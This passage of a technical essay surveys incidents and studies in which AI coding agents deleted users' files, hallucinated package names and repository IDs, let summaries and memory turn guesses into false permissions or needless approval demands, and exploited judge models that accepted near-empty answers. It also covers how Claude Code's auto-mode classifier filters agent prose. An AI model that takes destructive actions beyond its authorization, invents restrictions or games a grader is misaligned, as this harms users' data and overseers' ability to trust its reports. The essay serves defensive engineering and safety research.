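The second case is harder to classify. On August 26 the developer Sebastien Guillemot reported that Claude had erased a home directory. *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards*, from Tom's Hardware, says he had asked Claude Fable for a script to give each agent its own folder under `/tmp` and delete the folder afterwards. Fable began a safety review of the script. Anthropic's harness flagged the work as risky and switched to Opus 5, then to Opus 4.8. Opus 4.8 ran a test that compared the deletion targets with `/tmp` and the home directory, and 700 GB of data disappeared, including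 a week's work.

Tom's Hardware blames a "variable collision", which happens when two parts of a program use one name for different values. In Bash, a function can change a variable outside itself unless the programmer declares it local. This invented script shows how that can defeat a safety check:

```
may_delete() {
  dir="$HOME"            # the folder to protect
  [ "$1" != "$dir" ]     # is the target a different folder?
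}

dir="/tmp/agent-7"
may_delete "$dir" && delete_folder "$dir"
```

The check receives `/tmp/agent-7`, compares it with the home directory and correctly approves it. But it also sets `dir` to the home directory, so the last line deletes that directory. Adding `local` before the first `dir` would fix the script.

Guillemot's own post, which Campbell (2026) shared, focuses instead on a sandbox that didn't work, which Claude was testing by running `rm -rf` on the home directory. If Claude targeted the home directory on purpose and expected the sandbox to block the deletion, the shell ran the command as intended, and this was a reckless test rather than accidental injection. If a collision replaced the intended target, the command was malformed. 24 Канал's *Штучний інтелект Claude випадково знищив 700 гігабайтів даних на ПК розробника*, a Ukrainian news report, attributes the loss to a coding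 error, which supports the collision explanation. Tom's Hardware suggests that the switch to a weaker model may have contributed, but one run can't show whether Fable would have avoided the error.

The third case involved junctions, which are Windows folders that point to another location. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* describes an agent that was repairing software for analysing stock-options data. While rebuilding a test environment, it treated the junctions as ordinary folders and followed them into the live project. TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* identifies the agent as Claude Code and reports that it deleted 48,218 files in 103 seconds. The deletion also damaged the project's Git database, so the developer couldn't recover older versions from it.

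The technical cause is clearer here than in Guillemot's case, but the evidence is weaker. SC Media UK relied on TechRadar, which relied on a Reddit post that its author has since deleted.

### Invented names that turn out to exist

Most invented names only cause an error, because nothing with that name exists. An invented name causes trouble when it matches something real and the receiver fetches, installs or deploys it.

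In the main study of invented package names, *We Have a Package for You!* (2024), Spracklen and colleagues asked 16 models to write Python and JavaScript code, collected 576,000 samples, and checked the packages the models named against the official registries. On average, at least 5.2% of the packages from commercial models and 21.7% of those from open models didn't exist. The models are now several generations old, so these rates are out of date.

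The invented names are useful to attackers because models often repeat them. When Spracklen and colleagues repeated prompts that had produced an invented name, 43% of the names came back in all ten repetitions. An attacker can therefore ask a model ordinary questions, note the names it keeps inventing, register one and wait for other people's agents to install it.

Shared instruction files can spread a package name beyond one conversation. In January 2026, Charlie Eriksen of the security company Aikido described `react-codeshift`, a package name that a model had apparently blended from two real tools, jscodeshift and react-codemod. The name was in a collection of agent skills, which are instruction files that agents load for particular tasks, and copies of those files spread it to more than 200 code repositories. The files told agents to start the package with `npx`, which can download a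 package and run it in one step. Eriksen registered the name before an attacker could.

A similar problem can occur when an agent refers to a repository by its ID number. Guillermo Rauch, chief executive of the hosting company Vercel, described an agent that needed the ID of a user's GitHub repository and made one up instead of looking it up. The ID belonged to a stranger's public repository, so Vercel deployed the stranger's code, which was harmless, to the user's account. This fault would be hard to exploit because GitHub assigns the IDs, so an attacker can't choose one that a model tends to invent.

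Web addresses are more like packages, because anyone can register an unclaimed domain. In 2025 the security company Netcraft asked a model where to log in to 50 well-known brands. The model gave 97 domains, of which 64 belonged to the right brand, 5 belonged to unrelated businesses, and 28 were unregistered, parked or inactive. An agent that sent a password to one of the five unrelated businesses would have leaked it by accident. An attacker could also buy any of the unregistered domains and use it to collect passwords.

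### SQL and HTML output

A query can be valid SQL and still mean something other than its author intended. Suppose the support system's planner wants to delete one customer's stuck and failed jobs:

`DELETE FROM export_jobs WHERE account_id = 4812 AND status = 'stuck' OR status = 'failed'`

SQL applies `AND` before `OR`, so the database deletes the stuck jobs of account 4812 and the failed jobs of every customer. Brackets around the two status conditions would fix the query, but a narrow tool like `cancel_exports` removes the risk. If the planner must write its own SQL, the harness can run the deletion inside a transaction, inspect the affected rows and roll the deletion back if any of them belong to another account.

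In HTML, `<!--` opens a comment, which the browser hides until it finds `-->`. Suppose a support reply reads, "Remove the line that starts with <!-- but keep the export file." The customer sees only "Remove the line that starts with", because the browser treats the rest, including the warning to keep the export file, as an unfinished comment. The harness can prevent this by escaping each `<` that is meant as text.

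### The checks, in order

The first four checks can stop a wrong command before it has an effect. The last three limit the damage if one gets through. This table applies them to the incidents above:

| Check | Secrets in the GitHub issue | Deleted profile | 700 GB deletion | 48,000 files | Stranger's code deployed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate arguments | Stops it | No effect | No effect | No effect | No effect |
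| Fully resolved paths | No effect | Stops it | Stops it, if the check is outside the agent's script | Stops it | No effect |
| Confirmed names | No effect | No effect | No effect | No effect | Stops it |
| Dry run | Stops it, if someone reads the result | Same | Same | Same | Same |
| Limited permissions | Reduces the leak | Stops it | Stops it | Stops it, if the live files are read-only | Stops it, with a list of allowed repositories |
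| Sandbox | No effect | Stops it | Stops it | Stops it | No effect |
| Tested backup | No effect | Restores the files | Restores the files | Restores the files | Restores the earlier version |

The harness should start programs with a list of separate arguments wherever it can, and pass long text as a file. If it has to use a shell, it should escape each value once for every shell that will read it, using that shell's rules.

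**Fully resolved paths.** To resolve a path, the harness converts it to one standard form by expanding variables, removing steps such as `..`, following links and, on Windows, turning `/c/Users/` into `C:\Users\`. It then checks that the result is inside a folder where the agent is allowed to delete things. It has to compare whole folder names, because `/srv/app-old` begins with `/srv/app` but isn't inside it.

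Checking only the starting folder would have missed the junctions, which can be at any depth. The deletion code has to check each item and remove any link without following it. Some common tests for links also miss junctions. Python's `os.path.islink` returns false for them, and version 3.12 added `os.path.isjunction` to detect them.

This check belongs in a dedicated deletion tool. A filter that reads shell commands can't determine what `rm -rf "$dir"` will delete, because the variable gets its value only when the script runs. The tool should also be outside the agent's control. Guillemot's agent was writing the safeguard and testing it in the same session, so nothing else could stop a mistake from deleting the home directory.

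A package name that exists in a registry may have been registered by an attacker an hour ago. It is safer for the harness to allow only packages that the project already lists and to ask a person about anything new. That person should follow a link from the real tool's documentation instead of searching for the name the model gave. For a repository number, the harness can look up the owner and name and compare them with the user's request. It is better still for the harness, not the model, to supply the number, as with the account references described earlier. Passwords should go only to addresses on a fixed list.

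A **dry run** shows what a command would do without doing it. For a deletion, the useful output is the resolved target, the number of files and a few example files. A count of 48,218 would look odd for a test environment. The dry run has to follow links the same way the real deletion does, or its count will be too low.

Putting `echo` in front of a shell command isn't a dry run, because the shell runs anything in backticks before `echo` starts. With the bug report above, the shell would still execute `set`, though the output would appear on the screen instead of on GitHub.

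The agent should run under its own account with limited permissions. A backup job needs only to read the user's files and write to one backup folder, so an account with just those rights could not have deleted the profile. GoPlus recommended least privilege and isolated environment variables after the OpenClaw leak. If the shell's environment had held no other secrets, the leak could have exposed at most the token that `gh` uses to post issues. That token should work for only one repository and expire quickly.

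A sandbox is an isolated environment, such as a container, that holds only the files the task needs. Li and colleagues ran each benchmark command in a fresh folder inside a container with no network access, few environment variables and a 15-second time limit. An ordinary agent usually needs some network access, so a sandbox wouldn't have stopped the bug report. Whoever builds the sandbox should test it on a disposable machine by running commands that target a dummy file outside the sandbox.

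**Tested backup.** The agent's account must not be able to write to the backup, or one bad command can destroy both copies. A local Git repository isn't enough because its history sits on the same disk as the work, as the loss of the 48,000 files showed. The owner should also restore some files periodically, since an untested backup may be incomplete. A backup can't undo a leak. If secrets are published, the owner has to revoke every exposed key, because deleting the page doesn't remove copies other people have made.

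## Limiting what passes into summaries, memory and other agents

Checks on commands and paths examine an action just before it runs. They help less when the instruction behind the action is wrong, because the command then matches the instruction. Such instructions often come from an agent's own notes. When a conversation nears the limit of the context window, many harnesses have the model summarize it, then replace most of the history with the summary. This is called compaction. Agents also save memories for later runs and hand parts of a job to other agents. Any of these steps can drop a qualification from a statement.

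### How a guess becomes an order

In this invented case, the support system's planner is working on account 4812 when it notices some export files from March:

| Where the text is | Text | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Planner's reasoning | "The March export files are probably leftovers. I haven't checked whether the customer still needs them." | |
| Summary of the run | "Account 4812: the March export files are leftovers." | The doubt and the missing check are gone |
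| Stored memory | "Old export files are leftovers and can be deleted." | The account and the month are gone, and a permission has appeared |
| Task for a cleanup agent | "Delete all old files on the export server." | The permission has become an order |

At the first handoff, the summary leaves out "probably". The model that writes the memory receives only the summary, so it can't restore the word. That model also drops the account number, since a general rule looks more useful for later runs. The cleanup agent then deletes every customer's old exports, using a valid command in a folder where it has permission to delete files.

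Each rewrite looks like ordinary editing. To find the mistake, someone would have to compare the final task with the planner's original reasoning, which compaction has probably deleted.

### What summaries add

*Persistent Context Graphs for Efficient Memory Compaction in LLM Agents* (2026) reproduces the compaction prompt of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The prompt calls for a summary of progress, key decisions, constraints, user preferences and clear next steps, but doesn't require the model to mark which of these it has verified. The next model then receives the summary, prefaced by an instruction to build on the earlier work.

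In *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?*, Chu (2026) measured how often summaries invent rules. Small open-weight models worked on synthetic record-keeping, reporting and coding tasks, each with a hidden ledger of the agent's true permissions. At compaction, the model wrote a summary, and a fresh copy continued from it without seeing the user's request. In a set of 2,138 summaries, 1.2% of those from Qwen3-8B and 2.4% from gpt-oss-20b contained a restriction that the ledger contradicted. Fewer summaries contained a false approval, at 0.1% and 1.3% respectively. The true rates could be higher, because the two AI readers that confirmed these cases saw only summaries that a rule-based filter had flagged. OpenAI has reported a worse fault in training, where 2.15% of one model's summaries were flagged for instructions to hide failures or invent missing data.

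Many of the false restrictions began as guesses. In 46 of 64 cases from the development tasks, the agent's earlier reasoning had connected the action with approval, often tentatively ("Before publishing, I might need approval"). The summary then listed the approval as a requirement or a next step, although the ledger let the agent publish without it.

To test whether such sentences affected the successor's actions, Chu restored the environment to the moment of compaction and ran the successor again with neutral filler in place of the false sentence. In one case, a person had approved a rename and later withdrawn the approval, but the summary mentioned only the approval. The successor carried out the rename in two of four runs with the original summary and in none with the filler. Across two sets of replays, removing false approvals reduced the number of runs with unauthorized actions from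 24 to 7 out of 120. A later set showed a smaller drop, from 17 to 11 out of 48.

Removing false restrictions was less effective. On new tasks, the successor still asked for unnecessary confirmation in 119 of 148 runs, down from 126. Most of these restrictions arose after the agent asked to publish to the wrong place and the system refused. The summary then recorded the refusal as a general requirement for approval. Deleting that requirement still left the successor without the correct target. When Chu added the actual permission, including the allowed target, the successor asked for unnecessary confirmation in 43 of 148 runs.

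The easiest fix was to change the system prompt, which contained the vague sentence "Some actions need approval." Chu replaced it with one that required approval only for actions named in the rules or the user's request. False restrictions fell from 5.0% to 1.8% of summaries on the development tasks, and from 1.8% to 0.3% on new ones. Agents still asked for the approvals they needed about as often as before. The new sentence is safe only where the rules or the request name every required approval.

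Min and Chen (2026), in *Prune the Summary, Not the History*, traced summary entries back to their sources. They collected 667 summaries that OpenClaw's compaction prompt had produced on AppWorld, a benchmark of tasks in simulated apps, and had a model check whether each entry came from a tool's output or the previous summary:

| Section of the summary | Entries without a source |
|---|---|
| Exact identifiers | 3.4% |
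| Constraints and rules | 11.1% |
| Decisions | 21.0% |
| Open to-dos | 67.7% |
| Pending user requests | 86.1% |

An entry without a source can still be correct. Min and Chen didn't count the user's original request as a source, so even an accurate restatement of it counts as unsourced. The checking model was also strict, so the percentages are upper limits.

Their analysis of failures is stronger evidence of harm. In 29 of 35 failed runs, the action that caused the failure carried out a specific entry in the summary. Tool outputs supported only 4 of those 29 entries. In one run, a user asked the agent to reply to a friend with movie titles "as per their request". The summary turned this into a plan to send the friend "the comma-separated movie list", and the agent sent every title it had found, including ones the friend hadn't asked for.

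Each summary contained about four unsupported decisions and to-dos. Only about a fifth of these reappeared in the next summary, but the model kept writing new ones, so a single cleanup isn't enough.

### What summaries leave out

Omitting a restriction from a summary can do as much damage as inventing an approval. According to *Facts as First Class Objects* (2026), compaction tends to discard exact values, exceptions and fine distinctions first. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) found that in real coding sessions, compaction dropped instructions about how to work and what not to touch six times more often than descriptions of what to build. The model that continues from the summary may therefore have a complete description of the task but no record that one folder is off limits.

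Ordinary benchmarks may not reveal this. The same study found that task scores for models with million-token context windows barely changed when the harness forced compaction at thresholds between 160,000 and 380,000 tokens. Min and Chen did see success on AppWorld tasks fall from 84.1% to 76.8%, but their agents compacted much earlier, with inputs that peaked below 10,000 tokens on average.

*Agent Memory Is a Surface for Endogenous Authorization Laundering* (Cerruti, Okamoto and Erol, 2026) cites an incident from February 2026. An email agent's owner had told it to confirm before acting. Compaction removed that instruction, and the agent deleted over two hundred messages that the owner had only asked it to review.

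### False permissions in memory

Cerruti and colleagues then studied how permissions change as an agent updates its memory over many sessions. One model, the writer, turned a company's history into a memory. Another, the executor, received a request and that memory, but not the history. A hidden ledger recorded which requests were actually authorized. The researchers deliberately included outdated statements and advice from people who couldn't grant permission in the histories, but there was no attacker.

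In one of their examples, an approver lets a buyer spend up to $6,000 on lunches and coffee from a supplier, then narrows the permission to lunches only. A purchasing record later lists the supplier under lunches and reception refreshments. The writer copies that category into the stored permission, and the executor can then order $6,000 of refreshments.

The results depended heavily on how the writer built the memory. These are averages over procurement, cybersecurity and finance, with seven writers and two executors. "Typed" memory consists of structured records with fixed fields:

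| Memory | Unauthorized requests carried out | Legitimate requests carried out |
|---|---|---|
| Free text, written once from the full history | 1.3% | 97.4% |
| Free text, updated session by session | 14.9% | 90.2% |
| Typed, written once from the full history | 0.8% | 95.9% |
| Typed, updated session by session | 27.7% | 94.5% |
| Typed, updated, and rebuilt from the full history every three sessions | 4.3% | 96.0% |

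The executors weren't at fault, because even a more careful one would have had no way to notice the error. When a typed memory contained a false permission, they acted on it in 99.0% of trials. With a corrected memory and the same request, they took the unpermitted action in 1 of 390 trials.

With typed memory, the harness kept the old memory if an update failed validation twice, so a withdrawn permission could stay active. Suspending the affected permissions until an update succeeds would be safer.

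Memory writers also misread the agent's own log. When Cerruti and colleagues added a line to the history after each decision, the writers created 171 permission records that cited only those lines, compared with 4 in a control with neutral text. Unauthorized actions rose by less than three percentage points, but after three rounds the share of legitimate requests the agent carried out was 14.3 points lower than in the control. An agent's record of having ordered something should therefore go into a log that the memory writer can't use as evidence of permission.

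### One user's convention in another user's answer

A memory can also be correct for the person who caused it and wrong for everyone else. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *No Attacker Needed*, call this unintentional cross-user contamination. They tested it in two systems that share state between users, both running on GPT-4o:

- **EHRAgent** writes code to answer questions about hospital databases. It saves each question with its background knowledge and solution code, and retrieves similar records for later questions. Yang and colleagues used two databases, MIMIC-III and eICU.
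- **MURMUR** simulates a Slack workspace in which the agent sees the whole history of its conversations with every user.

The researchers wrote 34 conventions that made sense for one user but would cause errors for another. Each test ran a second user's task twice, once with the first user's interaction in the shared state and once without. The contamination rate, the share of runs in which the earlier interaction changed the result, was 59.6% on MIMIC-III, 70.7% on eICU and 57.4% on Slack.

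Yang and colleagues divided the conventions into three types. One of them, semantic contamination, changes what a request means. In one Slack test, a user agreed with the agent that #general was only for official announcements. Another user then asked the agent to post a survey in the channel with the most members. That channel was #general, but the agent posted the survey in #random.

Transformation contamination changes how the agent processes or presents a result. One hospital user wanted visit counts reported only as "zero" or "nonzero". A later user asked how many visits a patient had made and got "nonzero" instead of 1.

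Procedural contamination changes the method an agent uses. One Slack user approved of leaving messages with links out of an activity count because such messages were usually automated. The agent then left them out of a ranking for another user, which was supposed to cover all messages.

The errors were often hard to notice. On eICU, 98% of the failures were confident wrong answers. On MIMIC-III, 41% of the failures produced no answer, which a user would notice.

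These rates measure how susceptible the agent is once a relevant convention reaches it. They don't estimate how often this happens in everyday use. Yang and colleagues chose later tasks related to each convention and kept only those the agent completed correctly without it. EHRAgent's memory held five records, and it retrieved four of them for every question, so it would almost always retrieve the planted one. A company's memory might hold thousands of records, most of them irrelevant to any given request.

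The source was also a reasonable user request rather than a hallucination. The stored solution code is model output, so reusing it is close to accidental injection, but the experiment doesn't show how readily a rule that a model invented would spread.

### Sanitizing memories before storage

Yang and colleagues also tested a sanitizer, a GPT-4o prompt that rewrites each interaction before it enters the shared state. The sanitizer keeps the core task and any facts that apply to everyone, and removes personal preferences, formatting rules, local definitions and habits of work. If it can't separate them safely, it outputs NONE and the system stores nothing. Each cell gives the contamination rate without the sanitizer, then with it:

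| Type | MIMIC-III | eICU | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic | 59% → 28% | 89% → 63% | 83% → 0% |
| Transformation | 69% → 47% | 67% → 7% | 20% → 7% |
| Procedural | 44% → 41% | 64% → 50% | 67% → 7% |
| Overall | 60% → 41% | 71% → 33% | 57% → 6% |

On Slack, the convention exists only in the conversation's text, so deleting that text removes it, but in EHRAgent it is also in the solution code, which the sanitizer left largely unchanged. One user asked for the size of a change in a patient's breathing rate, regardless of direction. The sanitizer removed that condition from the question, but the saved code still subtracted the lowest reading from the highest. A later user asked for the change between the first and last readings and got 26 instead of −1.

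A program could find and remove a rounding rule, which is usually in one function call, but a procedural convention can shape the whole query, including which tables it joins and in what order. The agent also copied old code more often on MIMIC-III, whose queries usually involve more tables and are harder to write from scratch.

The sanitizer may miss unfamiliar conventions more often than these results suggest, because its prompt names several of the conventions in the test, such as rounding, month-only dates, costs in thousands of dollars and zero-or-nonzero answers. Yang and colleagues measured only contamination, so how much useful memory the sanitizer discards is unknown.

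One suggestion for systems that store code is to save a cleaned description of the task instead and generate new code each time. This removes the hidden convention, but the agent has to solve the problem again and will sometimes fail on a complicated database.

### Preferences attached to a tool's name

*Persistent Semantic Entities in Tool-Augmented LLM Systems* (Wang, 2026, ICML) examines state that survives outside any memory file. In its running example, one agent adds a tool named `normalize_data` to a shared registry, where it stays. The tool writes dates as year, month, day. A second agent later calls the same name expecting month, day, year. It gets dates in the wrong order, and the log shows only a successful tool call.

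Wang calls such leftovers persistent semantic entities and describes them by three mechanisms: a name that points to some behaviour (name binding), an event that activates it, and a route by which it spreads to other agents or sessions. Wang planted false facts, preferences, instructions and personas in 20 models. Depending on the model, between 20% and 100% of responses reflected the planted content.

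In a test that switched each mechanism on and off, contamination occurred only when name binding was on. Name binding alone produced contamination rates of 95% on Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite and 45% on Llama 3.1 8B. Wang acknowledges that this result is partly built into the test, which used name binding to plant the content. The test doesn't show that removing shared names would stop contamination that arrives by another route, such as a summary. It does support the simple precaution of including the owner and session in a tool's registered name, so that one agent's settings can't silently answer another agent's call.

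The kind of content also mattered. On Llama 3.1 8B, planted preferences and instructions still affected every test response after ten turns, while a planted sign-off style had mostly faded. Llama rejected false facts that contradicted its own knowledge, such as Lyon being the capital of France, but two Qwen coding models kept repeating the false facts planted in them. A model has nothing to check a preference against, or a claim that a customer's March exports are leftovers, so it has no reason to reject either.

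### Whether errors grow between agents

Wang found that planted contamination rose from 40% to 75%, a factor of 1.9, in a chain of four agents (a planner, an executor, a specialist and a validator). The conference abstract for *Persistent Semantic Entities in Tool-Augmented LLM Systems* gives an earlier figure, a factor of three, which the full paper replaces.

*Hallucination Cascade* (Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite for general knowledge. Chains of models answered questions in ten subject areas, with each model revising the previous answers. In chains of three, a score for unsupported claims fell from 0.422 to 0.272, but factual accuracy also fell slightly, from 0.789 to 0.769.

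The two results are compatible. In the chains Jamshidi and colleagues tested, every model received the original question and could check earlier answers against what it had learned in training. Wang planted content to see whether it would spread, and much of that content was the kind no model can check against its training. A handoff in the support system is more like Wang's case, because no model's training data shows whether a particular customer still needs a file. Adding another agent to the chain helps only if that agent has access to the evidence.

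### Gemini's goals and Grok's surname

*Gemini 2.5* (2025), Google's technical report on that model family, describes a long run in which an independent developer had Gemini 2.5 Pro play Pokémon Blue. The harness summarized the history every 100 turns and compressed the summaries again every 1,000 turns, while the model kept a list of goals.

At one point in the game, a thirsty guard blocks the way until the player brings a drink from a vending machine. In later remakes, the guard wants an item called TEA, which doesn't exist in the original. Gemini sometimes confused the two versions and spent many hours looking for the TEA. Google calls it "context poisoning" when false information about the game gets into the model's goals and summaries. The model can then take a very long time to abandon an impossible goal, because several parts of its context support it.

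Every 25 turns, a second instance of Gemini reviewed the same context and tried to point out hallucinations. Google reports that this critic sometimes caused fixations itself, and Wang's experiments suggest a reason. When models checked their output within the contaminated conversation, the results were very uneven, and contamination got worse on one model. A separate call with a clean context reduced contamination on all eight models tested, by 20% to 79%. For the second Pokémon run, the developer told Gemini to play as a complete newcomer, which prevented several of these mistakes but may have deprived it of useful knowledge.

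Grok 4, a model from xAI, picked up an earlier mistake from the public web. According to xAI's July 2025 explanation, quoted in Willison (2025), the model had no surname, so it searched the internet when users asked for one and found a viral meme about an incident in which it had called itself "MechaHitler". The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025) repeats xAI's account. Grok found the mistake in posts people had written about its earlier output, not in a memory it had saved.

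An agent that searches a company's wiki could similarly find its own old reports and treat them as independent evidence, although Grok's wrong surname was not itself an accidental injection. xAI changed Grok's system prompt to tell it not to trust outside sources about its identity. A company can do better with its own wiki by marking every page that an agent wrote and having the search tool exclude those pages.

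### What the remedies cost

| Remedy | Measured effect | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Typed handoffs | None by themselves: unauthorized actions were higher with typed memory (27.7%) than with free text (14.9%) | A schema, and code to check each field |
| Keeping only permissions from approved sources | Unauthorized actions fell from 23.5% to 7.3% | Legitimate actions fell from 93.1% to 53.2% |
| Expiry dates | Not measured separately | Repeated questions and repeated work |
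| Checking summary entries against tool outputs | 2.1 to 8.9 percentage points more tasks solved in all three attempts | One extra model request at each compaction |
| Rebuilding memory from the full history | Unauthorized actions fell from 27.7% to 4.3% | Up to three times the writer's input, and storage for the history |
| Discarding the context | Removes errors in the context, but not in saved memory | Lost progress |

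The figures on permissions come from Cerruti and colleagues, who averaged the two baselines for typed memory differently. The summary check comes from Min and Chen.

A typed handoff puts each kind of information in its own field. The planner's guess could look like this:

```
{"claim": "March export files are leftovers",
 "status": "unchecked",
 "source": "planner reasoning, run 318",
 "applies_to": "account 4812",
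 "expires": "end of run",
 "approval_id": null}
```

These fields help only if ordinary code enforces them. The memory store can reject anything with the status "unchecked", and the deletion tool can require an approval ID that matches the harness's record. The harness, not the model, should set the status to "checked" after it finds a tool result that supports the claim.

The source and scope also need to be enforced in code. *Learning from Others, Acting for You* (2026) found that models misused other users' preferences even when each preference was labelled with the user it came from and the prompt described these preferences as weak hints. In a study described in *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026), using separate stores for each user or filtering by owner blocked leaks from one user's memory to another. Gupta, Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues (2026), in *PiSAs*,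 found that better system design reduced unintended leaks between users, but that models still misjudged what they could share and with whom.

*Always-On Agents* (2026) proposes that a write to shared memory may keep or narrow the scope of a statement but must never silently widen it. This restriction would have stopped the cleanup rule at the second handoff, where the qualifier "account 4812" disappeared. The drawback is that people have to approve rules that really do apply to everyone.

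Filtering by source can be too strict. Cerruti and colleagues' filter deleted valid permissions if they also cited a colleague without authority to grant them. It also missed some false ones, because a record can cite the right approver but contain the wrong amount or end date. An expiry date limits how long such an error lasts. A permission should normally end with the task it was for, while a note about where a file is can last until someone moves it.

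Min and Chen's check runs after the model writes a summary. It splits the summary into entries, finds related passages in the tool outputs, and asks a separate model whether each entry is supported by those passages or the previous summary. The harness deletes unsupported entries and leaves the rest unchanged. This didn't increase the agent's own token use. The check must run at every compaction because the summarizer keeps adding unsupported entries. It works best when the harness always keeps the user's original request in context, since the check could otherwise delete the only remaining copy of the task.

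Deleting a false approval works much better than adding a correction next to it. When Chu planted false approvals in summaries, the agents that continued from them took the forbidden action in 53 of 142 runs. Appending the true permissions reduced this to 42, while replacing the false sentence with filler reduced it to 1. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* found no consistent benefit from saving the full history in a file for the agent to consult, so the harness has to compare the summary with the history itself.

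Rebuilding the memory from the full history fixes errors accumulated over many updates, but later updates can introduce new ones. In one test, Cerruti and colleagues found that the rate of unauthorized actions was 2.5% when the rebuild came after the last misleading messages, and 48.1% when two ordinary updates followed it. The best time to rebuild is therefore just before an action that is hard to undo.

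Discarding the context makes sense when an agent keeps returning to a false goal, as Gemini did. The harness should first check which actions the old run completed. It should also search the saved memories and shared tool settings for anything that run wrote, since a new run would otherwise load the same mistake. It should then start the new run from the user's original request and the current state of the files or database, without the old summary.

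## Protecting models that grade or approve other models' output

People often use a second model to check the first model's summary, plan or finished job. Min and Chen's summary check and the support system's grading model both work this way. The reviewing model is also a receiver, because it reads the text under review in the same input as its own instructions. That text can sway the verdict even if nobody wrote it for that purpose.

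### How a judge came to reward empty answers

*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes an extreme case that arose while training a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, by reinforcement learning. The model answered questions, a judge scored the answers, and training made high-scoring answers more likely. The judge, a larger model called Qwen2.5-72B, received each question, a correct reference answer and the small model's response, and had to output YES if the response matched the reference.

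During training, the responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens. On 5,000 new questions, the trained model wrote only "Thought Process:" 94% of the time. The judge marked about 90% of the model's responses correct.

That phrase is a common way for a model to begin an answer, and no outsider crafted it. Presumably a few early responses stopped there, the judge accepted them, and training then reinforced the behavior. A deployed agent that isn't in training doesn't face this pressure, but a retry loop can create a mild version of it. If the planner may rewrite its closing report until the grading model outputs PASS, the loop selects whatever wording the grader accepts. A second attempt should therefore require a new tool result as well as a new report.

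Zhao and colleagues then gave ten near-empty responses, including single punctuation marks, to a range of judges on five sets of questions. These are some of the results:

| Judge | Near-empty responses accepted, on average | Highest rate for one response on one question set |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 80.6% | 95.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.6% | 31.0% |
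| Claude Sonnet 4 | 12.4% | 57.7% |
| o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% |
| Master-RM-7B, the repaired judge | 0.1% | 2.9% |

An ordinary accuracy test would have missed the problem, because Qwen2.5-72B agreed closely with human graders on normal answers, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.88 (1 is perfect agreement).

Zhao and colleagues suspect that large judges solve the question themselves, then compare their own answer with the reference and neglect the response. In support of this, removing the question from the judge's input cut Qwen2.5-72B's error rate from 87.6% to zero on school arithmetic and from 78.7% to 2.8% on harder mathematics. The rate fell only from 62.3% to 50.1% on a set of open-ended questions, where a judge may also need the question to decide whether two answers mean the same thing.

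Asking the judge to reason step by step and taking the majority of five verdicts lowered Qwen2.5-72B's average error rate to 50.9% but raised Qwen2.5-7B's to 40.4%.

Zhao and colleagues proposed retraining the judge. They had a model write 20,000 solutions, kept only the first sentence of each, labelled these fragments as wrong and added them to 160,000 ordinary examples. The retrained 7B judge almost never accepted a near-empty response, and its agreement with human graders was 0.90, compared with 0.80 for the model it started from.

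They didn't use the repaired judge to train another model, however, and training can uncover new weaknesses. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, describes another hardened judge that was used in training. The average number of wrongly accepted answers per training run fell from 655 to 42, but a new search still found short strings that the hardened judges accepted 8.75% to 31% of the time.

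### Newer judges and the faults that matter most

Newer judges can be much better and still accept one kind of empty answer most of the time. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) tested 14 kinds of empty or evasive answer on 471 mathematics problems. Qwen3.8-27B accepted "Thought process:" on 1.5% of the problems, "True" on 0.4%, and nothing else. Qwen3.6-35B also rejected almost everything, but it accepted a lone opening brace on 84.7% of the problems.

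Lyu and colleagues also asked which weakness a model in training would exploit first. They multiplied three numbers to get what they call exposure:

exposure = responses per training step × share of responses with the pattern × share of those that the judge accepts

With 256 responses per step, a pattern that appears in 4% of responses and passes the judge 60% of the time is rewarded about 6.1 times per step. A pattern that appears in 0.3% of responses and passes 85% of the time is rewarded about 0.65 times per step. The first pattern is the greater risk, although the judge is better at rejecting it.

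The model learned to exploit the judge in 12 of the main training runs. The pattern with the highest exposure came first in all 12, while the pattern the judge accepted most readily came first in only 6. The evidence comes from one small model, which almost never produced the patterns by itself, so Lyu and colleagues had to plant them in its earlier training. The exploitation also occurred only on hard problems, where a wrongly accepted answer was often the only one in its group to earn a reward.

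An auditor can rank a grading model's faults by how often each one lets a bad report through in practice. If the planner never writes an empty report but writes a false report of success every day, the grader's passing every empty report matters less than its 10% chance of passing a false report of success.

Gupta and Joshi similarly conclude that the damage in training depends less on how often a judge errs than on whether the model being trained can find and reproduce the error. They also found that model judges mostly err by accepting too much, though some reject too much. Adding judges helps less than one might expect. In one study Gupta and Joshi cite, nine leading models made such similar mistakes that their votes counted for about as much as two independent ones.

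In general, a reviewing model fails when it bases its verdict on something other than evidence about the work. It may work out the answer itself and ignore the response, or accept the other model's claim that the task is complete.

### Why auto mode hides the agent's explanations

Claude Code's auto mode replaces most permission prompts with a classifier, a second model that allows or blocks risky actions. The harness gives the classifier the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but removes the agent's prose and tool results.

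Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives separate reasons for leaving the agent's prose and tool results out of the classifier's input. The agent's prose might persuade the classifier, for example by claiming that the user had implicitly approved an action earlier. Even an honest agent could make this claim, since it may believe an approval that it wrote itself. Tool results can contain an attacker's instructions, and the classifier rarely needs them, since an action such as sending passwords to an outside address is wrong whatever file or web page suggested it.

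Anthropic also tested other combinations of inputs to the classifier. Adding the agent's messages and the tool results made the classifier worse at catching overeager actions, in which an agent tries to help but goes beyond what the user authorized. When given only the tool calls, the classifier let the fewest dangerous actions through, but it also blocked actions that users had plainly asked for.

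The classifier works in two stages. The first gives a quick yes or no and leans towards blocking. If it blocks an action, the second stage reasons about the same input and makes the final decision. Anthropic measured both stages on three test sets:

| Test set | Error measured | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
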